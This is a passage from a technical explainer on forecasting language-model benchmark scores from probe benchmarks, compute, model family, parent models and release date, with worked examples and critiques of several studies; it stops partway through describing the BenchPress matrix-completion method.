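The term $\beta^\top S_m$ is a weighted sum of the components. The constant $h$ is the largest error the curve can reach, and Ruan and colleagues kept it between 0.8 and 1. If $h$ were 0.9, the curve would predict at least 10% accuracy even for the weakest models. In most of their experiments the best value was 1. They fitted the curve to accuracy, $1-E_m$, instead of error. When $h$ is 1, this only reverses the signs of $\beta$ and $\alpha$, and the forecast accuracy is $\sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$.

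For an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has $S = (1.2, -0.3, 0.1)$ and the fit gives $\beta = (1.5, 0.8, 0.5)$ and $\alpha = -1$. Then

$$\beta^\top S + \alpha = 1.5(1.2) + 0.8(-0.3) + 0.5(0.1) - 1 = 0.61$$

and the logistic function turns 0.61 into a forecast of 65%. A stronger model with a first component of 2.0 and the same second and third components would get 1.81, or 86%. The extra 0.8 in the first component adds 1.2 to the logit, which is worth 21 points here but would add only about 3 points for a model already at 95%.

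Since each component is a weighted sum of probe scores, the whole procedure amounts to a logistic regression on eight scores. Probe scores are so highly correlated that a few dozen models can't reliably determine eight separate weights, so the components limit the regression to three adjustable ones. Ruan and colleagues tried one to four components and found three the most reliable. They chose that number partly based on performance on held-out models, so the results of those tests may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

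### Expressing capability as compute

Within a model family, each component of $S$ rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log(C_m) + \nu_f$$

The slopes $\theta_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into each capability, and $\nu_f$ sets the starting level. Within the families, straight lines of this kind fit the first component with an R-squared above 0.9, but fit the second and third less closely.

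Substituting this line into the curve gives an ordinary compute scaling law for each family:

$$P_m = \beta^\top S_m + \alpha = w_f \log(C_m) + b_f$$

where $w_f = \beta^\top\theta_f$ and $b_f = \beta^\top\nu_f + \alpha$. Families differ in how much capability they get from their compute, but the curve that leads from capability to score is the same for all of them. This is the central assumption of the method. It would fail if, for example, two models had the same probe scores but only one had trained on tasks like those in the target benchmark.

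The same equation also allows a forecaster to compare models from different families on one scale. Solving it for compute gives

$$\log(\bar C_m) = \frac{P_m - b_f}{w_f}$$

Ruan and colleagues used Llama-2 as the reference family, so $\bar C_m$ is the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match model $m$ on the target benchmark. For a word-unscrambling task, their formula was $P = 2.00\log_{10}(\bar C) - 6.11$, with compute in units of $10^{21}$ FLOP. Llama-2 7B used 84 units, which gives a forecast of 9.4%, and Llama-2 70B used 840, which gives 43.5%. Any model with $P = 0$ has a forecast of 50% and a Llama-2-equivalent compute of about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, regardless of how much compute its developer used.

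A model's equivalent compute depends on the target benchmark, because $\beta$ does. A model that specialises in code could match a large Llama-2 model on one task and a much smaller one on another. Large gaps between actual and equivalent compute can also reflect how a model was made. Microsoft's small Phi models are far more capable than expected from their training compute, probably because they learned from text that other models had generated, and the estimate of training compute leaves out the compute used to generate it.

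### Forecasting "emergent" tasks

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears abruptly in larger ones, which makes it seem impossible to forecast from weak models. Ruan and colleagues argued that some of these abilities improve along a steep but smooth curve, and only look abrupt because researchers had measured too few points on it. If five models cover several orders of magnitude of compute, all five may lie on the flat parts of the curve.

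Their formula for three-digit subtraction is $P = 5.50\log_{10}(\bar C) - 8.92$, so the forecast climbs from 5% to 95% when compute grows by a factor of 12. In a family whose models are ten times apart in compute, subtraction scores could go from almost total failure to near-perfect from one model to the next. For unscrambling words, the same climb takes a factor of about 880.

The main test used four BIG-bench tasks that earlier research had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The fitting set contained 47 base models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B, and the test set contained the 30 models above that limit. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the limit to a quarter of that, because many models below the original limit already scored highly on them. The subtraction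 formula gives 84% at Llama-2 7B's compute and 16% at a quarter of it. They also dropped GSM8K from the probes for these tasks, because including a maths test would have made arithmetic too easy to forecast.

The forecasts closely matched the stronger models' scores on all four tasks, and often predicted where scores would begin to climb from models that scored only slightly above chance. Curves based on training compute or model size had much larger errors. When Ruan and colleagues changed the cutoff between weaker and stronger models, forecasts based on the three components still had a much lower overall error than those based on compute or size in seven of eight set-ups.

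The method did less well on converting text to phonetic symbols, where the forecast curve did not match the stronger models' actual trend. Ruan and colleagues suggest this is because none of their probes covered the relevant ability. Forecasts can also be very uncertain when only a few models in the fitting set score above chance, as happened with the Persian questions.

Some of the fitted formulas are also fragile. In the one for subtraction, a single extra point on XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to, adds 0.34 to the logit, which raises a forecast of 50% to 58%. Three extra points would raise it to 74%. Rerunning a test or changing its software can shift a score by one to three points. It's hard to see why understanding pronouns should matter so much for subtraction, so the weight probably reflects a coincidence among the models in the fitting set.

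### Forecasting agent benchmarks

An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Agent benchmarks are expensive to run, so forecasting their scores from cheap probes would be especially useful. Ruan and colleagues tested such forecasts on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which each combine several kinds of agent task into one score. They used models further trained to follow instructions, and took the probe scores from those same models.

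GPT-4 and Claude 2 have no published compute figures, so the paper split the models by agent score instead of compute and held out the strongest tenth. The test models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The forecasts were close to the actual scores, even though every model in the fitting set had scored at least 10 points lower than the test models. HumanEval had the largest weight in the fitted formulas for both benchmarks, which suggests that programming ability mattered most for these agents.

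One or two held-out models are very little evidence, because many curves could pass close to a single point, and a slightly different method might have done just as well by luck. Ruan and colleagues also tried a harder split on AgentBench, fitting the curve on 80% of the models and testing it on the remaining 20%. The forecasts followed the general trend but were too low. Anyone using such a forecast to judge risk would underestimate how capable a coming model is.

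### Forecasting the gain from a prompting technique

The method can also forecast how much a technique will help stronger models. Ruan and colleagues studied two techniques on GSM8K. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains worked examples, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency samples several of these chains of reasoning (five in this study) and combines their answers.

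They fitted a separate curve for each way of prompting, again with 47 weaker models for fitting and 30 stronger ones for testing, and with GSM8K removed from the probes. The gap between two curves is the forecast gain. Entering the compute of two Llama-2 models into the published formulas gives these forecasts:

| Prompting method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples without reasoning | 6.5% | 17.0% |
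| Chain of thought | 16.7% | 60.7% |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 17.9% | 66.0% |

Chain of thought adds 10 points for the smaller model and 44 for the larger, whereas self-consistency adds about 1 and 5. Without a curve like this, someone who had tested chain of thought only on small models would have badly underestimated its benefit for larger ones.

Forecasts from capability components were accurate for the stronger models and more reliable than compute-based curves. The advantage was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, where compute alone gave reasonable forecasts of the average score, possibly because averaging over many tasks cancels out some of the differences between model families. Capability components still gave better forecasts for the Phi models, whose compute poorly predicts their ability.

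### The forecasts registered in May 2024

Adjusting a method until it fits the held-out data can make it look better than it is. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on new models four months later. By 1 September they had collected 20 base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B.

The formulas for the emergent tasks extrapolated accurately to the new models. The formulas for prompting techniques gave reasonable forecasts, though Ruan and colleagues describe the results for prompts without reasoning as "a bit off". Even these forecasts were more accurate than those based on compute.

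This is the strongest evidence in the original study, since nobody could change the formulas after seeing the results. However, the formulas require a new model's probe scores, so nobody could have used them in May to predict how Llama 3.1 405B would perform. Most of the new families were also successors to families in the original data, such as Qwen2 after Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 after Gemma, so the check provides little evidence about models trained very differently.

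Ruan and colleagues also fitted new curves for three harder benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They had to include stronger models in the fit because too few weak ones scored above chance, and they left out benchmarks on which no existing open model did reasonably well. The method can forecast further improvement once some models score above chance. If every model still scores near chance, the data contain almost no information about when scores will start to rise.

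### Choosing which models to run

Someone who creates a new benchmark has to run it on several models before fitting a curve, and running 47 would often cost too much. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for small sets of models that determine the curve almost as well as the full set. Their rule, called V-optimality, comes from the statistics of experimental design. It chooses the set $\mathcal{M}$ that minimises

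$$\text{Tr}\left(S^\top S\,(S_{\mathcal{M}}^\top S_{\mathcal{M}})^{-1}\right)$$

Here $S$ is a table with one row per model and one column per component, $S_{\mathcal{M}}$ contains only the rows of the chosen models, and Tr sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix. For a linear regression, this sum is proportional to the expected prediction error across all the models.

With one component, the rule reduces to the sum of the squared components of all models divided by the same sum for the chosen models. If five models have components of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the sum for all models is 10. Choosing the models at −2 and 2 gives 10/8, or 1.25, while choosing those at −1 and 1 gives 10/2, or 5. The wider pair is better because the same random error in a score changes the slope of the fitted line less when the points are far apart. With three components, the chosen models must also differ in their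 mix of abilities, for instance with some unusually good at code.

Ruan and colleagues searched combinations of whole model families, always including Llama-2. For a budget of 12 models, they recommend three Llama-2 models, two Llama-3 models, three DeepSeek-Coder models and four Falcon models. This set covers weak and strong models and includes a family that specialises in programming.

To test the rule, they repeated the GSM8K experiment with 12 of the 47 weaker models and obtained nearly the same curves. The forecasts stabilized with a little more than eight models. Choosing models at random gave much worse forecasts, even with 16 models.

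The list is now out of date, but the rule can select from any collection of models with probe scores. The rule doesn't take the target benchmark into account, so if that benchmark is hard, it may select several weak models that all score zero. Those scores would reveal little about the slope of the curve. A forecaster could avoid this by running a middling model first and excluding models that are clearly too weak.

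Careful selection reduces the number of target scores the method needs, but it still needs some to estimate $\beta$ and $\alpha$.

### Later tests of the method

Two later studies support the basic idea on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) sorted 38 models by release date, fitted curves on the earlier ones and forecast the scores of the later ones. They predicted each of six benchmarks from the first principal component of the other five. The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 points for forecasts from Chatbot Arena ratings and 10.2 points for forecasts from training compute.

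However, Pimpale and colleagues could not use principal components for their own forecasts of agent performance because many leading models lacked some of the necessary probe scores, so they used Chatbot Arena ratings instead. Ruan and colleagues had avoided this problem by working mostly with open models, which they could test themselves. Published scores for leading models have many more gaps, and matrix completion handles missing scores better than principal component analysis does.

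Kearns ran a larger test on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For each task, he calculated five principal components from the other 18, fitted a curve to the lowest 80% of scores and forecast the top 20%. Forecasts from the components were more accurate than forecasts from model size on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.47 against 3.56 on a transformed scale similar to the logit. His own method, which separates capability from model size, had an average error of 1.16, but its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant.

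Two tasks, Web of lies and Temporal sequences, accounted for more than half of the components' total error. Web of lies tests whether a model can work out who is telling the truth in a chain of statements, and performance on it had little to do with model size or with performance on some of the other tasks. Temporal sequences depends mainly on a factor that Kearns found mostly in the largest models, so a curve fitted to the lowest 80% of scores would have had little chance of capturing the rise in performance. The method had shown the same two weaknesses in 2024, when it predicted poorly for an ability the probes did not cover and for tasks on which few weak models had made progress.

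Evidence about newer agent benchmarks is more mixed. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared base models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test with their instruction-following versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, and found only weak correlations for all three. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

The finding by Qin and colleagues doesn't directly refute the 2024 result, because they looked at one probe at a time and used probe scores from before the models' final training, which may heavily affect ability as an agent. But their finding does reveal a problem with using old probes for new models. When all the strong models have nearly the same MMLU score, that score can't explain why one is a much better agent than another.

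Qin and colleagues got much stronger correlations from probes that resemble the target more closely. They built these probes by turning records of successful agent work into multiple-choice and text-completion questions, such as which step an agent should take next. A forecaster can therefore keep the logistic curve but may need to replace the probes as models improve.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, obtained better results with models from 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of four agent benchmarks, they chose 100 questions from a pool of about 60,000 non-agent questions and forecast a model's benchmark score from its results on those 100. Like an observational scaling law, their method compresses these results into a few components, but it works with individual questions and fits a straight line. They left out each of the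 14 models in turn, chose the questions using the others, and forecast the missing model's score. The forecasts were off by 3.8 points on average.

The average miss varied widely between benchmarks. It was 5.8 points on GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that require browsing and tools. On SWE-bench Verified it was 2.1 points, but the correlation between forecast and actual scores was only 0.61. The models' scores must have been close together, so even small misses could put them in the wrong order. Predicting the score of one left-out model is also easier than forecasting a stronger generation's, because most of the left-out models lie between others in ability. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models with a new architecture or kind of training.

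Song and colleagues' choice of questions also differs from what the 2024 formulas would suggest. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the selection relied mainly on visual puzzles and questions about web pages and included few programming questions. They explain that most of the models already solved the programming questions, so those questions no longer distinguished between models. The best questions for predicting a benchmark score may therefore test quite different skills from the benchmark itself, and they may stop being useful when new models arrive.

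Agent scores also depend on how many tokens the agent may use and on the software around the model. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that overall success rates rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens allowed. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple agent program, while the best public program known to use that model reached 62.2%. The 2024 method gives one forecast for each capability vector, so it would predict the same score for both programs.

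A forecaster can reduce this problem by fitting the curve only to results from one agent program with one token budget. Song and colleagues kept the program fixed by taking all their agent scores from a leaderboard that runs every model in the same one. The forecast then applies to that program, and a developer who builds a better program may get a much higher score from the same model.

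## Using training compute, release date and model family

An observational scaling law needs the target model's scores on probe benchmarks, so it can't forecast the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet. A developer deciding whether to build a larger model has to rely on the planned number of parameters, the planned amount of training text and the scores of smaller models trained with the same recipe. An outsider often knows less, perhaps only who is building the model and roughly when it will come out.

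### One compute curve for every family

David Owen took the simplest approach in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), fitting a single logistic curve to models from many families. In Kearns's notation, the forecast for a model with training compute $C$ is $\sigma(\beta\log C+\alpha)$, where $\beta$ and $\alpha$ belong to the benchmark and are the same for every family. On a multiple-choice test even a guessing model gets some answers right, so the curve also needs a floor. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write the general form as

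$$s = g + (1-g)\,\sigma(\beta\log C + \alpha)$$

where $g$ is the share that guessing would get right. With four options $g$ is 0.25, and a model halfway up the curve scores 62.5%.

Raw compute can flatter a model. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Owen corrects for this with scaled compute, which Pimpale and colleagues also use. It starts from a standard formula for a model's loss (its error at predicting text) with $N$ parameters and $T$ training tokens:

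$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{T^{b}}$$

Scaled compute is the least compute that could have reached the same loss with the best balance of $N$ and $T$. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are 1 and both exponents are ½. A model with $N=4$ and $T=64$, in arbitrary units, has a loss of $E+0.625$, and the product $NT$ is 256. A balanced model with $N=T=10.24$ has the same loss and a product of 105, so the first model's scaled compute is 41% of the compute its developer used.

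*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) reports Owen's finding that average scores over many tasks rise smoothly with scale across model families, while scores on individual tasks are harder to predict. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 20 tasks have independent errors of typically 15 points each, their average is typically off by $15/\sqrt{20}$, or about 3.4 points. Averaging helps much less when the errors share a cause, such as a family with unusually poor training text.

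Individual tasks differ widely in how closely performance follows scale. Kearns fitted logistic curves to results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, using parameter count instead of compute. Parameter count explained the most variation on Ruin names, a task about wordplay (52%), and the least on Web of lies (12%).

Some of those causes affect a model's scores on more than one task. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. A model that does unusually well for its size on one task therefore tends to do so on others. Part of this may reflect the amount of training text, which his curves leave out. In a forecast from compute alone, all of this counts as random error, although a single score from a related model would reveal some of it.

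### What one scored relative adds

Maia Polo and colleagues designed their method, Sloth, for a developer who has tested a small model and wants to predict the performance of a larger one from the same family. An ordinary compute scaling law requires several scored models from that family. Owen's curve requires none, but it doesn't account for family. Sloth uses the same slopes for every family and a separate intercept for each, and one scored model is enough to estimate a family's intercept.

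The method works with a few capability factors, which Maia Polo and colleagues call skills. The level of skill $k$ in a model from family $f$ is

$$S_{fk} = a_{fk} + b_k\log N + c_k\log T + d_k\log N\,\log T$$

The intercept $a_{fk}$ measures how efficiently the family turns resources into that skill, and includes the effect of everything particular to the family, such as the quality of its data. The other three coefficients are the same for all families. If $b_k$ and $c_k$ were equal and $d_k$ were zero, the skill would depend only on compute. The last term lets extra parameters raise the skill more when there is more training text. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the skills, passed through a rising curve whose lower limit accounts for guessing. The curve can be the logistic function or a shape that a small neural network learns for each benchmark.

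Suppose there is one skill, with $b=0.5$ and $d=0.2$, and a four-option benchmark whose logit rises by 2 for each unit of skill. Logarithms are to base 10, and tokens are in trillions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens has scored 55% on the benchmark, and its developer plans to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text.

1. Remove the effect of guessing: $(0.55-0.25)/0.75 = 0.40$, which has a logit of −0.41.
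2. Ten times as many parameters raise the skill by $0.5+0.2=0.7$ and the logit by 1.4, to 0.99.
3. Convert back: $\sigma(0.99)=0.73$, and $0.25+0.75\times0.73$ gives a forecast of 80%.

If the small model had scored 45%, the forecast would be 70%. If both models had been trained on only 1 trillion tokens and the small one had still scored 55%, the extra parameters would help less and the forecast would be 73%.

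Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They had data on 30 families. For each test family, they kept only the smallest model in the fitting data and forecast the scores of the others. They also removed the family's close relatives, so that a base model's instruction-following version could not reveal the answer. These are the average absolute errors from *Sloth*, in score points:

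| Method | Family's own intercept? | Leaderboard v1 | Leaderboard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Compute | Yes | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Parameters and tokens | Yes | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Principal components forecast from compute | Yes | 6.0 to 7.3 | 5.4 to 6.0 |
| Sloth with two to four skills | Yes | 4.1 to 4.3 | 2.9 to 3.5 |

On v1, most of the improvement comes from having a score for another model in the same family. Adding a family intercept to the plain compute curve reduces error by 2.9 points, and the rest of Sloth reduces it by less than one more point. On v2, the two reductions are about the same size. Sloth's error ranges cover versions with different numbers of skills. The best number was four on v1 and two on v2, so someone who has to choose it in advance may not get the lower error.

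Estimating a family's intercept from one smaller model can also make forecasts worse. On GSM8K, a school maths test, adding the family intercept cut the compute curve's error from 12.4 points to 5.7, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, it raised the error from 6.4 to 9.0. The plain compute method estimates each intercept from a single score, so an unusual score on one benchmark directly shifts the forecast. Sloth estimates a few efficiency terms from all of the small model's scores together, and its error on TruthfulQA was 3.8 to 4.9 points. Shared skills may not fully explain the lower error, because the version with parameters and tokens has no shared skills and still reached 4.5. Unlike the plain compute curve, that version learns the shape of each benchmark's curve.

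Sharing skills also reduces the number of parameters to estimate. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and $F$ families, Sloth has $69+3F$ parameters, while the compute method with family intercepts has $36+12F$. For 30 families, the totals are 159 and 396.

Assuming that model families share a slope is a convenient approximation. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) found that how performance depends on size differs between families. They also found that one model from the target family, combined with another family's scaling law, is sometimes enough for an accurate estimate. Borrowing a scaling law in this way would be most likely to fail for a family with an unusual architecture or kind of training.

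### Spending the same compute differently

Sloth treats parameters and tokens separately, so it can give different forecasts for models trained with equal compute, whereas a predictor that used only compute would give them the same forecast on every benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues used Sloth's fitted slopes to estimate the best way to divide a budget of about $1.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, slightly more than Llama-2 13B used. For reasoning, the best choice was 72 billion parameters and 0.45 trillion tokens. For knowledge, which here means mostly common sense and school science, it was 2.15 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Both answers are at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, so the general pattern of more parameters for reasoning and more tokens for knowledge is more believable than the exact numbers.

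Instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) greatly improved the instruction-following skill in every family they plotted, more than size or training text did. It improved reasoning in some cases and worsened it in others. They therefore treat the base and instruction-tuned versions as separate families with separate intercepts.

Sloth can also forecast benchmarks outside the original table. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted it without either version of Llama 3 70B, then used other models' HumanEval scores to fit a curve that predicts programming scores from skills. Applying this curve to the skills Sloth predicted for the two 70B models gave reasonably accurate forecasts of their HumanEval scores. For AgentBench, they had to drop the family intercepts, the source of the method's main advantage, to avoid overfitting.

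They used the same skills to forecast performance when a model may try each question many times. If the chance of solving question $j$ in one attempt is $p_j$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p_j)^k$. This requires a forecast for each question, because sets of questions with the same average chance can give different scores. For example, two questions with a 10% chance each give an expected score of 65% after ten attempts. If one has a 20% chance and the other has none, the average is still 10%, but the expected score is 45%. The forecasts closely followed the actual results for three held-out models, including Llama 3 70B.

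### Joining size to capability factors

Sloth assumes that a model's skills follow exactly from its size, its training text and its family. Kearns's structured capabilities model leaves room for individual models to differ. It uses size alone as the input, and has two layers:

$$S_{mk} = w_k\log N_m + u_{mk}$$
$$z_{mb} = \lambda_{b1}S_{m1} + \dots + \lambda_{bK}S_{mK} + e_{mb}$$

In the first equation, model $m$'s level of capability $k$ depends partly on its size and partly on a remainder, $u_{mk}$, that size doesn't explain. The second equation converts the capabilities into $z_{mb}$, the model's score on task $b$ after a logit transform that allows for guessing. The error $e_{mb}$ covers quirks of the task, such as its wording or answer format.

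Kearns argues that the older methods each leave out one of these parts. Factor analysis leaves out size. A scaling law based on size has no $u_{mk}$, so it must give the same forecast for all models of the same size. Principal components have no $e_{mb}$, so the quirks of individual tasks get mixed into the capabilities.

The evidence that the dominant factor is only a proxy for size is weaker than he suggests. With untransformed scores and no size term, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, which transforms the scores and includes size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when he transformed the scores and left size out, so the transform alone was enough to break up the dominant factor.

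Including size did improve the model's fit. The Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity and is better when lower, fell by about 3,300, even after a penalty of 10 for the five additional coefficients. Size therefore helps explain the scores, even if it doesn't change how they divide into factors.

The structured model's forecasts were more accurate than those from principal components on 12 of 19 held-out tasks, but about 70% of its total advantage came from one task, Temporal sequences. Its forecasts also used each language model's scores on the other 18 tasks. If a language model has no scores, its $u_{mk}$ is unknown and the best guess is zero, so the forecast depends on size alone. Adding a family term like Sloth's would improve that guess.

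### Design choices and parent models

Some methods also use developers' decisions other than model size and the amount of training text. Tamura and colleagues describe one by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which gives a neural network a dozen facts about each model, including its family, context window (how much text it can process at once), number of layers and batch size (how much text it learns from at each training step). The network also receives facts about the task, such as the ability tested. Among the facts about the model, the amount of training text, the family and the batch size influenced the predictions most. Batch size may matter mainly because it indicates who trained the model and how, in which case it would be a poor guide for a new developer's models.

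Most open models are modified versions of other models, so their parent models offer a more direct clue to their performance. Developers can modify a model by fine-tuning it, which continues its training on new data, or by merging it with other models, which combines their parameters. Tamura and colleagues collected these parent relationships for 2,934 models from the descriptions that developers publish on Hugging Face.

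Their simplest method predicts each answer from the average of the parents' results. If a merged model has two parents and only one of them solved a question, it gets a 50% chance. Their main method is a form of matrix completion that represents model $m$ by a list of numbers, $v_m$, and adds a penalty to keep relatives similar:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{m,n} A_{mn}\,\lVert v_m - v_n\rVert^2$$

Here $A_{mn}$ is 1 if one of models $m$ and $n$ came directly from the other and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a new model without scores, the penalty pulls $v_m$ towards the average of $v$ over its parents. Once the model has scores, they can move $v_m$ away from that average.

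Tamura and colleagues judged the forecasts by their correlation with actual performance:

| Test models | Neural network with design facts | Average of parents | Matrix completion with parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 derived from Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.460 | 0.367 | 0.719 |
| 200 of many kinds | 0.256 | 0.523 | 0.579 |

The gains are larger than the 7 to 10 percentage points in the paper's abstract, but the comparison favours methods that use parent models. The neural network received only each model's architecture, size and whether it was fine-tuned or merged, and only the last of these varied among the Qwen models. The Qwen test also covers only 18 models, so the correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.89, which overlaps widely with the interval for 0.46. The second test is more convincing, and in it a plain average of the parents did nearly as well as the full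 method.

Parent models' scores predict some of a child model's abilities better than others. Among the Qwen models, the parents' average score had a correlation of 0.61 with the child's score on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, but only 0.18 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. This is consistent with Maia Polo and colleagues' findings on instruction tuning. A forecaster can use the parents' scores to predict knowledge and reasoning, but needs other evidence for whatever the new training was meant to change.

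Correlation only shows whether the forecasts rank the models well, which is enough to choose the most promising of ten possible merges. The forecast scores can still be wrong, because predictions that are all 15 points too high can have a perfect correlation.

### Forecasting from the release date

Leading developers seldom publish enough information for any of these methods. As Pimpale and colleagues point out, the training compute of most leading models is no longer public, and parameter counts and amounts of training text are often missing too. Release dates are almost always available. They are linked to ability only indirectly, because later models are generally trained with more compute and better methods. A compute figure does not capture the improvement in methods.

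Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast the best benchmark score that any model will reach by a given date or level of compute. Two predict the score directly from date or compute with a logistic curve. The other four first forecast a measure of general capability with a straight line, then convert it to a benchmark score with a logistic curve. The measure is either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or the Chatbot Arena rating.

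As an example of the two-step route, suppose the best rating was 1,300 in January 2025 and rises by 10 points a month, reaching 1,420 a year later. If the logit of the benchmark score is $(\text{rating}-1350)/50$, the forecast score rises from 27% to 80% over that year. If ratings rise by 8 points a month instead, the forecast reaches only 72%. When the benchmark is on the steep part of its curve, a small error in the slope of the rating trend causes a large error in the forecast score.

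They backtested the routes (forecast results that were already known) on the same 38 models and six benchmarks as in their test of principal components. They fitted each route on the oldest quarter of the models and forecast the next, then added that quarter to the fitting data and repeated the process. Only models that set a new record counted towards the error. The root mean squared errors, in score points, were:

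| Starting from | Directly to the benchmark | Through Chatbot Arena rating | Through first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts from release date were more accurate than forecasts from compute on both two-step routes and slightly less accurate on the direct one. These differences come from only a few record-setting models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so they are weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. The straight-line fits had R-squared values of at least 0.91, but these overstate how reliable the lines are, because a series of records can only go up and a rising line will fit almost any such series fairly well.

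For agent benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues chose the route from date to Chatbot Arena rating to score. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a computer security test, in one simple agent program with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. METR supplied the scores of eight models on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering for machine learning and gives human experts a score of 1. A second set of forecasts added the best published results, most of which came from more elaborate programs. In early 2025 they made these predictions:

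| Benchmark | January 2026, simple program | January 2026, best programs | When the best programs reach 90% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | – |

For RE-Bench, they expected agents to match the experts around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval spans nearly eight years, which is too wide to be much help in planning. Even the narrower interval for SWE-bench spans almost two years.

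The two forecasts for SWE-bench are 33 points apart because only the higher one includes gains from better programs as well as better models. It therefore depends on people continuing to improve the programs at a similar pace. The lower one is for a new model in the same simple program with the same limits, and a leaderboard record can't test it.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that both forecasts could be too low. Their data came mostly from models that had improved through more training, and OpenAI's o1 had just shown that models could also improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. A trend line based on release dates reflects such a change only after several models have made it. It also gives identical forecasts for two models due in the same month, so it cannot be used to compare them.

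### Tasks that do not scale smoothly

All these methods assume that scores follow a smooth curve as models grow. Multiple-choice tests can break that assumption even when models improve steadily. Kearns explains that the software behind the Open LLM Leaderboard takes the option to which a model gives the highest probability as its answer. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most tempting wrong one 0.25, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the other two options less probability, the right one 0.40 and the tempting one 0.45. It gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did.

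To forecast the score, a scaling law would therefore have to predict both the probability of the right answer and how the remaining probability divides among the wrong options on each question. Many of these reversals cancel out over a large test, but they may not if the questions share the same kind of misleading wrong option.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* predicts a model's loss on a task from its parameters and training tokens, then predicts its accuracy from that loss. The error was below 2 points on four tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and averaged 4 points across all the tasks. Kearns's tests include a much worse case, Temporal sequences, where forecasts from model size had a squared error seven times the average for all 19 tasks.

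Random variation between training runs adds to the problem. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas report that retraining the same model from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to 4%, as much as some published design changes do. This variation can distort a forecast that relies on one small model from the same family. To identify unreliable tasks beforehand, developers using the model-ladder method measure how much a small model's results on each task vary over the last few saved stages of training. An outsider who has only the final published score can't do this check.

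## Filling in a model's missing scores from the ones it has

Models with the same training compute or release date can differ widely in ability. A few of a model's own scores capture some of that difference, and matrix completion uses them to estimate the model's missing scores. It doesn't require a fixed set of probe benchmarks, so a forecaster can start from whatever scores have been published. Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed one such method, BenchPress, for their score matrix.

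### How BenchPress fills a cell

The method has four steps:

1. Convert every percentage score to a logit. Ratings with no upper limit, such as those from the programming contest site Codeforces, stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark's column, as in principal component analysis.
3. Estimate each missing value from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level and a correction for how well the two suit each other.
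4. Reverse the first two steps to get back to a percentage.

In step 3, the estimate for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + (\bar x_m - \bar x) + (\bar x_b - \bar x) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

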